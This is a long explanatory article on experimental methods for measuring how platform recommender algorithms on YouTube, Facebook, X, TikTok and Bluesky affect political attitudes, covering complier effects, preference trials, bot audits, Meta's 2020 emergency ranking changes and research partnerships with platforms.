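In a forced-exposure experiment, researchers randomly assign the videos that participants must watch. The difference in later attitudes between groups is the video's average effect across the whole sample, which can differ greatly from its effect on a platform, where people choose what to watch. Suppose a partisan video shifts the attitudes of people who would never choose it by 6 points on a 100-point scale, but has no effect on its regular audience, who already agree with it. If the regular audience makes up 10% of the sample, the experiment finds an average effect of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 points, even though the video has no effect on the platform, where only its regular audience watches it.

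In a free-choice experiment, researchers randomise which recommendations people see and let them choose what to watch. This measures the effect of offering those recommendations, given that people ignore many of them. Liu and colleagues note that such effects tend to be smaller than those of forced viewing, partly because fewer people watch the opposing arguments that might persuade them. Forced viewing is less artificial where the platform itself plays the next video, as YouTube does with autoplay and Shorts.

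### Why heavy and light viewers are not comparable

When participants can choose, it is tempting to look inside the treatment group and compare people who watched a lot with people who watched little. An invented experiment shows what goes wrong. Researchers put a political video at the top of the treatment group's page and leave the control group's page alone. Everyone then rates their support for a policy from 0 to 100. The sample contains three types of people, but the researchers can't tell who belongs to which:

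| Type of person | Share of sample | Average support, treatment group | Average support, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches with or without the recommendation | 20% | 70 | 70 |
| Watches only with the recommendation | 30% | 55 | 50 |
| Never watches | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| Everyone | 100% | 50.5 | 49.0 |

The video raises support by 5 points among people who watch because of the recommendation. But within the treatment group, average support is 61 among those who watched ((0.2 × 70 + 0.3 × 55) ÷ 0.5) and 40 among those who did not. This 21-point gap is about four times the true effect because the watchers include enthusiasts who would have found the video anyway.

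Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) warn in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that researchers often distort their results by controlling for a variable that the treatment may have changed. The Facebook advertising experiments showed that adjusting for what is known about each person solves only part of the problem.

### The complier effect

Researchers can instead estimate the effect of watching from the two randomly assigned groups as a whole. In the invented experiment, the recommendation changes the behaviour of only 30% of the sample, the compliers. If it does nothing to anyone else's attitudes, the whole intention-to-treat effect comes from them:

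ITT = share of compliers × effect on compliers

The share of compliers is the difference in viewing between the two groups. Half of the treatment group watched the video, as did 20% of the control group, so the share is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. Rearranging gives:

complier effect = ITT ÷ change in exposure caused by assignment = (50.5 − 49.0) ÷ 0.30 = 5 points

This matches the true effect in the table, and the researchers did not need to know who the compliers were. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

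- Assignment is random, and one participant's assignment does not affect another's attitudes.
- The recommendation changes whether some people watch.
- Nobody does the opposite of what the assignment encourages, for example by avoiding the video only because it appears at the top of the page.
- The recommendation affects attitudes only by getting people to watch the video. This is the exclusion assumption.

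Dividing by 0.30 also multiplies the uncertainty, so a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 2.7 points for the ITT becomes about 1 to 9 points for the complier effect. The larger estimate is no stronger as evidence, and it applies only to people whose behaviour that particular recommendation changed. People who watch a creator to win a $20 quiz may react differently from people who respond to a suggestion alone. When nearly everyone complies, as on X, the complier effect and the ITT are close.

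The invented experiment treats watching as all or nothing. When people watch different amounts, researchers often divide the ITT by the change in minutes or videos watched instead. This gives an average effect per minute or video, but using it to predict the effect of a much bigger change assumes that the twentieth video persuades as much as the first.

### How a recommender breaks the exclusion assumption

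The exclusion assumption is difficult to satisfy on a real platform because an intervention rarely changes only one video. Suppose the researchers in the invented experiment had subscribed the whole treatment group to a political channel. The platform might take the subscription as a sign of interest and recommend other political videos, including to people who never watch the channel. If this extra material moves everyone in the treatment group by 0.6 points, the ITT rises from 1.5 to 2.1, and the formula gives:

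2.1 ÷ 0.30 = 7 points

The channel's true effect on compliers is still 5 points. The error equals the effect of the other content divided by the change in exposure, so it is larger when fewer people comply. With 5% compliers, the ITT would be 0.05 × 5 + 0.6 = 0.85, and the formula would give 17 points.

In Yu and colleagues' YouTube experiment, videos that nobody had chosen to watch doubled the share of news in people's recommendations. In Chmel and colleagues' experiment, encouraging people to follow creators increased their total time on social media. An estimate of the effect per news video or per creator would wrongly include the effects of these other changes.

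If the recommender adds related videos only after someone watches the recommended one, the assumption still holds, but the estimate now combines the effect of the first video with the effect of everything the recommender showed because of it. That combined effect is useful to a platform deciding whether to promote the video, but it does not measure how persuasive the video is by itself. The ITT avoids this problem because it measures the effect of the whole intervention, by any route.

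### Asking people what they would choose

A complier effect describes people who respond to one particular nudge. Preference trials, which come from medicine, estimate effects separately for people who would and would not choose the content. Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, set out the steps:

1. All participants state which item they would choose.
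2. They answer unrelated questions, so that their stated preference is less likely to influence what they do next.
3. The researchers randomly assign them to a free-choice group or a forced-exposure group.
4. People in the free-choice group pick an item, and people in the forced-exposure group get one at random.
5. Everyone answers the same questions about the outcome.

Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) explain in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* that asking people about their preferences before the treatment can change how they react to it, while asking afterwards may record an answer that the treatment has already changed.

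With only two options, researchers can estimate the effects without asking for preferences at all. Suppose the options are a political video and a cooking video, and 40% of the free-choice group pick politics. Average support for a policy is 51.2 in the free-choice group, 50.0 among people forced to watch cooking and 54.2 among people forced to watch politics. The free-choice and forced-cooking groups differ only in what the 40% who prefer politics watched, so the effect on those people is:

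(51.2 − 50.0) ÷ 0.40 = 3 points

The free-choice and forced-politics groups differ only in what the 60% who prefer cooking watched, so the effect on those people is (54.2 − 51.2) ÷ 0.60 = 5 points. An ordinary forced-exposure experiment would have given only the average effect across all participants, 4.2 points.

These formulas resemble the one for the complier effect and rely on a similar exclusion assumption. A video must have the same effect on a person who picked it as it would have had if the researchers had assigned it. The assumption fails if someone resents the assignment or stops paying attention because of it.

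The subtraction doesn't work with a third option. If people can choose Fox News, MSNBC or a cooking programme, those forced to watch Fox include some who would have chosen MSNBC and some who would have chosen cooking. Researchers can't use the free-choice group to separate their reactions to Fox, because neither type watches it there. They have to rely on what people said they would choose.

People's stated preferences only partly predict what they choose. In Knox and colleagues' experiment, with television clips and 3,023 American adults, 91% of those who said they preferred entertainment chose it when given a choice, but only 78% of those who said they preferred news from the opposing side chose that. People whose choice differed from their stated preference also reacted differently. Among those who chose like-minded news, people who had said they preferred it rated it 0.67 on a 0-to-1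 scale, while people who had said they preferred entertainment rated it 0.60. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) found a related mismatch in six months of logs from a news recommender, where stated preferences captured people's main interests but not the full range of what they read.

Knox and colleagues calculate the highest and lowest effects compatible with the data, which depend on how much people who state a preference differ from people who act on it.

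### Selection and persuasion by partisan news

*Persuading the enemy* (De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues, 2019) used this design with 7,298 Americans and three kinds of article. The Fox News and MSNBC articles were nearly identical, except that Fox's opposed legalising marijuana and MSNBC's supported it. The third kind came from the Food Network and covered subjects such as saving money on groceries. Participants then answered ten questions about drug policy, which the researchers combined into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

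In the free-choice group, 61% of Republicans picked Fox and 45% of Democrats picked MSNBC. People who had preferred and read Fox scored 0.16 higher on the index than people who had preferred and read MSNBC, a gap of 0.72 SD. The forced-exposure group shows how little of this gap came from the articles. Reading Fox rather than MSNBC moved people in the conservative direction by:

- 0.04 among those who preferred entertainment
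- 0.035 among those who preferred Fox
- 0.018 among those who preferred MSNBC, which was not statistically significant

If both groups of partisan readers had read the MSNBC article, the gap between them would have been about 0.125 (0.16 − 0.035), so most of the original 0.16 gap reflects differences between the people who choose each outlet. But the articles did persuade readers, and the researchers calculate that giving each group the other side's article would have narrowed the gap by about a third.

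De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues conclude that partisan news is most likely to persuade people who would rather read entertainment. The evidence that the groups differ is weak, because the confidence interval for those who preferred entertainment (0.014 to 0.074) includes the estimates for all three groups. Between 16% and 18% of the free-choice group picked something other than their stated preference. Without any assumption about how such people would have reacted, none of the effects would be statistically significant. Even a difference of 0.01 between the average opinions of people who state a preference and people who act on it would make the result for those who preferred entertainment uncertain.

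The experiment also used a single article and no recommender. It separates people who seek out partisan news from people who would see it only by accident, but it does not measure how often a platform shows that news to either group.

### Slanted suggestions on an imitation of YouTube

Liu and colleagues added a recommender to the experiment. On their imitation of YouTube, participants watched real videos and chose from suggestions that the researchers had collected from YouTube and then rearranged. Four studies recruited 8,883 people:

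| Study | Began | Issue | People recruited | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2021 | Gun control | 2,583 | First video and mix of suggestions |
| 2 | April 2022 | Minimum wage | 2,442 | First video and mix of suggestions |
| 3 | April 2022 | Minimum wage | 2,826 | First video and mix of suggestions |
| 4 | May 2024 | Minimum wage | 1,032 | Fixed sequences of constant or rising extremity |

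In Studies 1 to 3, people answered questions about the issue and then, a week later, watched up to five videos. They had to watch at least 30 seconds of each before skipping ahead. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. The researchers analysed data from 6,044 people across the three studies, after removing repeat participants and people who did not engage with the videos.

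For someone picking at random, the slanted menu's three matching videos out of four give a 75% chance that the second video matches the first, 25 percentage points more than the balanced menu's two out of four. Because each new menu depends on the latest choice, one video from the other side reverses the slant, and the advantage halves at every step:

(25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + 3.125) ÷ 4 ≈ 12 percentage points

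Conservatives' viewing shifted by this full amount, and liberals' by half of it. Under both menus, liberals and conservatives picked their own side's videos 4 to 5 points more often than if they had picked at random. They might have done so more often if videos were easier to judge from their thumbnails. In a separate test, people guessed a video's political leaning better than chance, but they found liberal gun-control videos especially hard to identify.

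The slant of the suggestions also affected how long some people watched. With slanted suggestions, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer in Study 3, and moderates who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less in Study 1. Both changes are large compared with the average session of 23 minutes. They also undermine any estimate of a complier effect, because the menus changed how much people watched as well as the political slant of what they watched.

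### Limits on the attitude effects

The researchers measured policy attitudes on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They calculated that Studies 1 to 3 could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. Only two shifts remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests, both in Study 3. Conservatives became more conservative by 0.03, and moderates who had started with a conservative video did so by 0.05.

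For conservatives in Study 1, the confidence interval excluded effects above 0.04. An effect that large would mean that 16% of people moved one step on each five-point question. This result limits the effect of the suggestions tightly but the effect of the videos only loosely, because slanted suggestions changed only about 12% of conservatives' choices across the three studies. If attitudes responded only to what people chose, and in proportion, the upper limit for someone who switched from all-liberal to all-conservative videos would be about 0.04 ÷ 0.12 = 0.33, a third of the whole scale.

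The first video detectably influenced moderates' attitudes only when the later suggestions were slanted. When the suggestions were balanced, it had no clear effect on attitudes or later choices. Slanted suggestions may have mattered because they continued the first video's slant, but the difference in results between slanted and balanced suggestions could also be due to chance.

Study 4 tested the "rabbit hole" theory, which holds that platforms lead people to ever more extreme videos. Participants could not choose their videos and watched a sequence that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The increasingly extreme sequences had no detectable effect compared with the constant ones, but moderates' attitudes did depend on whether they had watched liberal or conservative videos. The researchers had to construct the increasingly extreme sequences because YouTube's own suggestions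 did not escalate, and extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones.

Liu and colleagues call their studies "naturalistic experiments". The videos, suggestions and page design were realistic, but participants were not using their own YouTube accounts, and the suggestions did not depend on their viewing histories. Every video was about the same issue. Participants could choose a side but could not switch to music or football, as many would at home. In preference-trial terms, people who prefer entertainment had to watch politics. This forced viewing may have made the effects on attitudes larger than they would be on YouTube, while the lack of personalisation may have made them smaller.

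Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof for claims about polarization by algorithms has shifted. That is reasonable for the claim that a session of slanted suggestions substantially changes most people's views on a familiar issue. Guess, one of the researchers, limits the conclusion to ruling out "modest-sized effects on opinion over the short term" (Pavlak, 2025, in *Research Record*).

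### Bots that copy a person's viewing

Hosseinmardi and colleagues separated recommendations from choices on YouTube itself, using counterfactual bots that start from the same person's viewing history. They define the person's contribution as:

preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what a recommendation-following bot watched

The researchers took 125 viewing histories from a large panel of American desktop users, 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right content. After the bots had watched the same history, one always played the top suggestion beside the current video, another picked at random from the top 30 suggestions there, and a third picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers repeated most runs because YouTube can give different recommendations to accounts with identical histories.

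For centrist viewers, the person and the bots ended up with similar content. With ten more far-right videos in the viewing history, the gap between the person and the bots was about 0.02 to 0.03 wider on the partisanship scale, where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08. The method also helped explain an earlier finding that people who watch several far-right videos in a row tend to watch more partisan content afterwards. Bots with the same run of videos in their history drifted back towards the centre when they followed recommendations, which suggests that the run reflected a change in the person's interests rather than a reaction by YouTube.

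Another experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a far-right viewer switches to moderate videos. After about 30 moderate videos, the suggestions beside each video were indistinguishable from those shown to a centrist. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones. A longer far-right viewing history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the suggestions beside videos.

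The bots' results apply to YouTube after its 2019 algorithm change, and the researchers compressed months of viewing into two or three days. More fundamentally, the subtraction overstates the role of preference, because the real person may have found many of the far-right videos through YouTube's recommendations. Suppose that one of 30 suggestions is far-right and the person clicks on it. A bot choosing at random would usually play one of the other 29, so the method attributes the difference to the person's taste, although the person might never have found the video without the suggestion. Earlier recommendations could also have helped form that taste. The experiment therefore cannot show what heavy partisans would watch without recommendations.

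Newer audits use AI agents to simulate users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) kept the agents' behaviour fixed while changing signals of age, gender and location, and compared algorithmic with chronological feeds. Most average effects of these signals were small and not statistically significant. Political leaning had a larger effect, as the algorithm amplified toxic content by 80% for simulated left-leaning users but not for right-leaning ones.

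Neither kind of bot can show whether the content persuades anyone, and milder content is not necessarily less persuasive. A committed far-right viewer may be unmoved by another far-right video but change their mind after a moderate one on an unfamiliar subject. Researchers could use bots to estimate how recommendations change viewing, then combine that with an estimate of persuasion from an experiment on people. That would work only if the people and videos in the two studies were similar. But heavy far-right viewers, for whom the bot experiments found the largest differences, are rare in ordinary survey samples.

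## What the platform's algorithm does during an experiment

In a field experiment on a live platform, researchers assign participants to feeds, but the company controls nearly everything else. It determines what each feed contains and can change the ranking rules during the study, and its software keeps adjusting to what participants do. The randomised comparison can still be valid, but the company's control affects what it measures. A result that seems to be about the algorithm in general may apply to only one version of it, at an unusual time.

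### One switch, many changes

Moving people to a chronological feed changes many things at once. When Guess and colleagues did this on Facebook, participants saw more political content, more posts from untrustworthy sources, and more posts from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. They also saw fewer uncivil posts and spent less time on the site. Some of these changes could increase hostility toward the other party, while others could reduce it.

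An invented example shows how the effects could cancel out. The outcome is the gap between people's ratings of the two parties, in degrees, and the effects simply add up:

effect of the switch = Σ (change in exposure × effect per unit of exposure)

| What changes | Change per day | Effect per unit (degrees) | Contribution (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from untrustworthy sources | +10 posts | +0.10 | +1.0 |
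| Other political posts | +20 posts | +0.05 | +1.0 |
| Uncivil posts | −15 posts | +0.10 | −1.5 |
| Time on the platform | −10 minutes | +0.05 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | 0.0 |

The experiment would find no effect even though all four changes matter. On another platform, the same switch might remove only 5 uncivil posts a day. Removing them would narrow the gap by 0.5 degrees, and the switch would widen it by one degree overall.

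The Instagram results make it less likely that the null results on Facebook came from opposing effects cancelling out. The chronological feed raised political and untrustworthy content by much smaller percentages on Instagram than on Facebook, and Guess and colleagues report a fall in uncivil content only for Facebook. Attitudes did not change detectably on either platform, even though the mix of content changes was different. A simpler explanation is that all the effects were small, rather than that they cancelled out on both platforms.

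On X, switching the algorithm off also changed feeds in ways that could offset each other. Gauthier and colleagues found that it reduced posts from liberal activists by 0.23 SD, but increased posts from liberal news outlets by 0.50 SD and from conservative ones by 0.28 SD. Switching the algorithm on increased posts from conservative activists by 0.37 SD and reduced posts from liberal news outlets by 0.43 SD. The two sets of changes were not exact opposites, which might help explain why only switching the algorithm on changed attitudes, although the estimates come from just 599 people.

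Whether bundling is a problem depends on the question. A legislator who wants to make platforms offer a chronological feed needs to know the total effect, after any opposing effects cancel out. Someone who wants to know whether incivility polarizes people needs an experiment that changes how many uncivil posts they see and as little else as possible. Such an experiment could randomize two changes separately, so that some participants see fewer uncivil posts, some see more political posts, some get both changes and some get neither. With the invented numbers, comparing these groups would show the separate effects of −1.5 and +1.0 degrees, which the single switch combines. Chmel and colleagues included non-political creators for a similar reason, to separate the effect of political content from that of extra time online.

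### Meta's emergency measures in 2020

A company can also change the feed that the control group sees. Guess and colleagues' experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. During that period, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes in their paper.

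In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that these measures altered the control condition and could mislead readers about how Facebook normally works. They used a separate Meta dataset of how often users viewed links to articles from more than a thousand news sources. They classified the sources using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses the accuracy of news outlets. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower than before. Ratings from another service, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

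This is a comparison over time, so other events around the election may have contributed to the fall. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of untrustworthy content differs from the one in the experiment, and that the two periods only partly overlap. They add that a surge in election misinformation could have hidden some of the measures' effect. The public does not know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

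Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. This is the 68.8% increase reported earlier, seen from the other direction (1 − 1 ÷ 1.688 ≈ 0.41). A rough calculation shows how much of the gap the emergency measures could explain. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share is 59.1. Suppose the measures reduced only the algorithmic figure, by 24% throughout the experiment. Without them, it would have been:

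59.1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78

The gap would then have been about 22%. But the fall began on 3 November, so it covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Spread over the whole period, the reduction averages about 13%:

59.1 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 68

This gives a gap of about 32%. On these assumptions, the measures account for between a fifth and a half of the reported difference. The ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. If the measures also reduced such content in the chronological feed, for example by limiting how widely people shared it, they would explain less of the reported difference.

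### The response to the criticism

*Science*, where the original paper appeared, published the criticism in September 2024 with an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). The editorial said that Meta's emergency efforts may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

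Guess and colleagues warned in their paper that the results might have been different with another ranking system, as Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge. But readers could not tell from this general caveat that Meta had changed the system during the experiment. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique of research partnerships with platforms, argues that the omission raises fundamental questions about transparency, because none of the original publications explicitly mentioned Meta's measures. A later paper from the collaboration did discuss them, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *A New Study Uncovers How Information Spread on Facebook*.

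The measures weaken claims about Facebook in ordinary times much more than they weaken the randomised comparison itself. Meta aimed them at all users, and participants kept their randomly assigned feeds, so any systematic difference in attitudes between the groups was still an effect of those feeds. But the experiment compared a chronological feed with Facebook's algorithm as it worked that autumn, which may not have been typical.

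A company could bias the comparison by secretly changing the ranking for only one group. Bagchi and colleagues raise the related concern that companies could temporarily improve their algorithms if they know researchers are studying them. They do not show that Meta did this, and the election gave Meta another obvious reason to change its algorithm.

The measures' effect on the null results for attitudes is unclear. If they removed misinformation mainly from the algorithmic feed, they widened the difference between the two groups' feeds. Finding no change in attitudes despite this unusually large difference would be stronger evidence that this kind of misinformation had little effect over three months. But the measures may also have removed inflammatory political posts. In that case, the control group saw a milder feed than usual, and the experiment could have missed a polarizing effect of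 the normal algorithm.

Meta's records of what appeared in each participant's feed could help answer this question. Researchers could compare the two groups before 3 November and again after it. If the gap in untrustworthy content widened, the size of the change would suggest how much the measures contributed, without relying on a comparison of all users over time.

### When the recommender learns from the treatment

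A recommender can change during an experiment even if the company does not change its rules, because it keeps learning from users' behaviour. The feed participants see in the fourth week depends partly on how they reacted to the treatment in the first. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) warn in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that a measurement at a single point in time therefore cannot reveal how users and recommendations have influenced each other.

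An experiment on a public health campaign shows how much the algorithm's behavior can matter. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that was trying to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m. for a week, the platform raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest, but only for a randomly chosen group. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

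Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity content:

1. Before the campaign, the system rarely showed these users celebrity videos, so it had little chance to discover its mistake.
2. The campaign put more of the videos in their feeds, and many users responded well to them.
3. The system learned from these responses and continued to recommend related content after the campaign.

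The platform's records support this account. Recommendations shifted towards related content, and the effects depended on how much of that content people had seen before. But the researchers randomised the campaign, not the system's learning, so their evidence for the mechanism is indirect. A more direct test would randomly exclude some treated users' responses from the recommender's training data.

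The same process can strengthen or weaken a political treatment. Suppose an experiment adds *d* political posts a day to someone's feed. For every extra political post the person sees, the recommender adds another *r* posts because of how they respond. If the person ignores or hides the posts, *r* is negative. Once the feed settles down:

total extra posts = d + r × total extra posts = d ÷ (1 − r)

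If the experiment adds 10 posts, a person ends up with about 14 extra posts when *r* is 0.3 and about 8 when *r* is −0.3, so two people with the same assignment can receive very different amounts of political content.

In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, videos played in the background increased the share of news in YouTube's recommendations, and the share was still high a week after the videos stopped. In Levy's experiment, Facebook was less likely to show participants posts from opposing news outlets than from like-minded ones, even when they had subscribed to both.

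The intention-to-treat effect includes the recommender's response, so it is a poor estimate of how persuasive a fixed number of posts would be, or of what would happen on a platform that learns differently. Experiments that use browser extensions have this problem too. If an extension hides hostile posts, participants can't reply to them, and the platform's algorithm may treat the missing replies as a sign of lower interest and send fewer such posts. Researchers can check for this by recording what the platform sends as well as what the extension displays.

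### Different feeds for different users

Algorithmic feeds differ from person to person, and some of the differences follow party lines. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 for *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Participants completed a survey on 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and installed a browser extension that collected posts from their algorithmic and chronological feeds. An AI model then identified the values each post expressed.

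Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that the accounts people followed generally posted content that matched their values, but X's algorithm tended to promote posts that conflicted with them. The algorithm favoured posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and showed fewer about caring for others, being dependable or protecting nature. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, according to the research team's account in Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*.

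The researchers think replies may explain the mismatch. They tracked what participants did on X for 24 hours after collecting the feeds. People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but they often replied to posts that did not, and Democrats did this more. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but X's algorithm weighted them heavily. It may therefore have treated angry replies as a sign of interest and shown people more of what annoyed them.

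The study does not establish that this loop caused the mismatch. The researchers did not randomise how often people replied, and they recorded the replies after collecting the feeds. Epstein told 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that X might simply have more right-wing content. Another of the study's findings suggests a simpler explanation for the party difference. Posts popular across X tended to fit Republican values better, and Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm strongly favours popular posts. It could therefore show Democrats more posts that conflict with their values even if they never replied to any.

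In an X post quoted by 404 Media, Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, confirmed that angry replies to content had led X to show people more of it, but said the company had since changed the algorithm. The algorithm now gives much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, which Bier said had greatly reduced "ragebait". If so, the study describes an earlier version of the feed.

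An algorithm can show Democrats and Republicans different posts, which complicates comparisons between them in an experiment. On X, switching the algorithm on seemed to move Republicans and Independents to the right but barely affected Democrats. Because the two groups also saw different posts, this result does not establish that Democrats are harder to persuade. The conservative share of political posts rose by 3.9 percentage points for Democrats and only 1.8 points for Republicans and Independents, so the overall change in political slant does not explain the result. However, a post that clashes with someone's values may provoke rather than persuade them, so the number of conservative posts is not a good measure of the treatment's strength.

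The 2024 audit of TikTok described at the start found a similar imbalance. An earlier version of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), describes the method. Each week, the researchers created 21 automated accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Nine first watched up to 400 videos favouring Democrats, nine first watched up to 400 favouring Republicans, and three went straight to the recommendations. All of them then watched what TikTok recommended for the rest of the week.

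TikTok accounts trained on Democratic videos received about 8% more content from the opposing side than accounts trained on Republican videos did. Likes, views, comments and follower numbers did not explain the imbalance, which came mainly from videos attacking a party. Angry replies are also an unlikely explanation, because the accounts trained the algorithm by watching videos. The researchers could label only videos with transcripts, about 23% of the total, but a check suggested that these were representative. TikTok may not have intended the imbalance, even though engagement figures don't explain it.

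The company could also stop the research. Only 323 of the 567 weekly runs were usable, partly because TikTok detected and shut down some of the automated accounts. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to continue until after the presidential inauguration in January 2025, but TikTok strengthened its bot detection after 11 November, which ended data collection.

### Working with the company

If a company cooperates, researchers don't have to evade its defences. They can recruit larger samples, change feeds on phones and record everything that participants see. The company may also tell them when it changes its algorithm, but the dispute over Meta's emergency measures shows that readers of the study may not find out.

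Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said that the outside academics had full operational and intellectual independence. But Michael Wagner, the project's rapporteur, observed more than 500 hours of its meetings and called the arrangement "independence by permission". He told Hendrix, in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023), that the arrangement was not a model for future collaborations.

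The academics controlled the research designs and the interpretation of the results, within limits that Meta set. Meta paid for the project, but the academics took no money from the company. They could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses, but they did not have the raw data on individual users. Some of them wanted to invent new ways of changing the feed, but Meta refused. The academics therefore could not address the problem of bundled treatments by designing an intervention to isolate one ingredient, such as incivility.

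Researchers also depended on the company to tell them what was possible. Meta refused one team's request for data on the connections between users. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or Meta's staff had withheld information. Former employees had told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

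Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to have the smallest effects. This was practical, because experiments were quicker to analyse than studies that combined several kinds of data. But the first headlines were largely about null results, and Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, used these results to argue that there was little evidence that Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization. *Science* objected to Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal.

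*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* also argues that findings become harder to replicate when academics use a platform's own classifiers and categories. In the Meta experiment that removed untrustworthy sources, all the measurement tools belonged to Meta, and 12 of the 30 authors were current or former employees, according to the University of Technology Sydney article.

### Working without the company

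Few researchers can work with a platform. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), says such collaborations are rare. Joshua Tucker, who co-led the Meta project, is a co-author.

Independent researchers choose their own questions and keep their own data, but they have less control over the experiment and often know less about what happened in it. For most participants, Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on self-reports of which feed they had used. They also note that X could have changed its algorithm during the experiment without their knowledge. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* recruited a large sample on three platforms, but could re-rank only the content those platforms sent to people's browsers.

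| Approach | Who controls the ranking | What researchers can record | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership, as with Meta in 2020 | The company, which decides what researchers may change | Full records of participants' feeds, though the company holds the raw data | The company restricts the questions and the data |
| A setting on the platform, as on X in 2023 | The company | Feeds of participants who install an extension | Smaller samples, and changes to the algorithm that researchers cannot see |
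| Re-ranking with a browser extension | Researchers, using posts the platform has already selected | What appears in the browser | No control over phone apps or over the original selection |
| A researcher-run feed on an open platform | Researchers | Posts the server sends to each participant | An unusual group of users, who can switch to other feeds |

### Running the feed on an open platform

Open platforms let researchers control the ranking without a company's permission. Condom-Tibau and colleagues explain that these platforms separate the shared rules for accounts and data from the apps and feeds that people use. Outsiders can therefore replace one part while the rest of the network continues as normal. On Bluesky, an experiment with a custom feed works like this:

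1. The researchers write a ranking program and run it on their own server, which collects public posts from the network.
2. Participants add the feed to their usual Bluesky app, on a phone or a computer.
3. When a participant opens the feed, the app asks the server for posts. The server checks which group the person is in and returns an ordered list.
4. The app displays the posts in its normal design, and participants can like, share and reply to them as usual.

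This makes several of the earlier problems easier to solve. Researchers can change the amount of incivility while keeping the amount of politics the same. They can leave the control group's ranking rule unchanged for the whole experiment and publish its code. They could also randomly assign people to a feed that adapts to their behaviour or one that doesn't. Comparing the two groups would show how much adaptation adds to the effect, which researchers could only infer from the experiment on late-night videos.

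Researchers have started to use these possibilities. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a Bluesky feed that recommends academic papers to each user. Condom-Tibau and colleagues cite other work that tested alternative feeds during major political events or modified an app to reduce emotional manipulation.

Researchers who control one feed on Bluesky still don't control the rest of the platform. Participants can open other feeds, and the researchers' server records which posts it sent but not necessarily which ones people read. Bluesky can change its app or moderation during an experiment. A small research team may also struggle to build a feed as engaging as a commercial one, and participants who find it dull will stop using it.

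Results from experiments on Bluesky apply only to its users and to feeds that researchers have designed, and this is the hardest limit to overcome. People who join a newer network may differ politically from those who stay on Facebook or TikTok. An experiment on Bluesky can show that promoting a certain kind of post changes attitudes there, but not how much of that content TikTok promotes or how TikTok's users would react to it.

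### Data access under EU law

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from the largest platforms. Researchers have been able to request publicly accessible data since 2023, according to *Puppets or partners?* (2026). To request data that is not public, they must first be vetted. The European Commission adopted detailed rules for this in July 2025, and a portal for requests opened that autumn. The first decisions were expected in late February 2026, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025).

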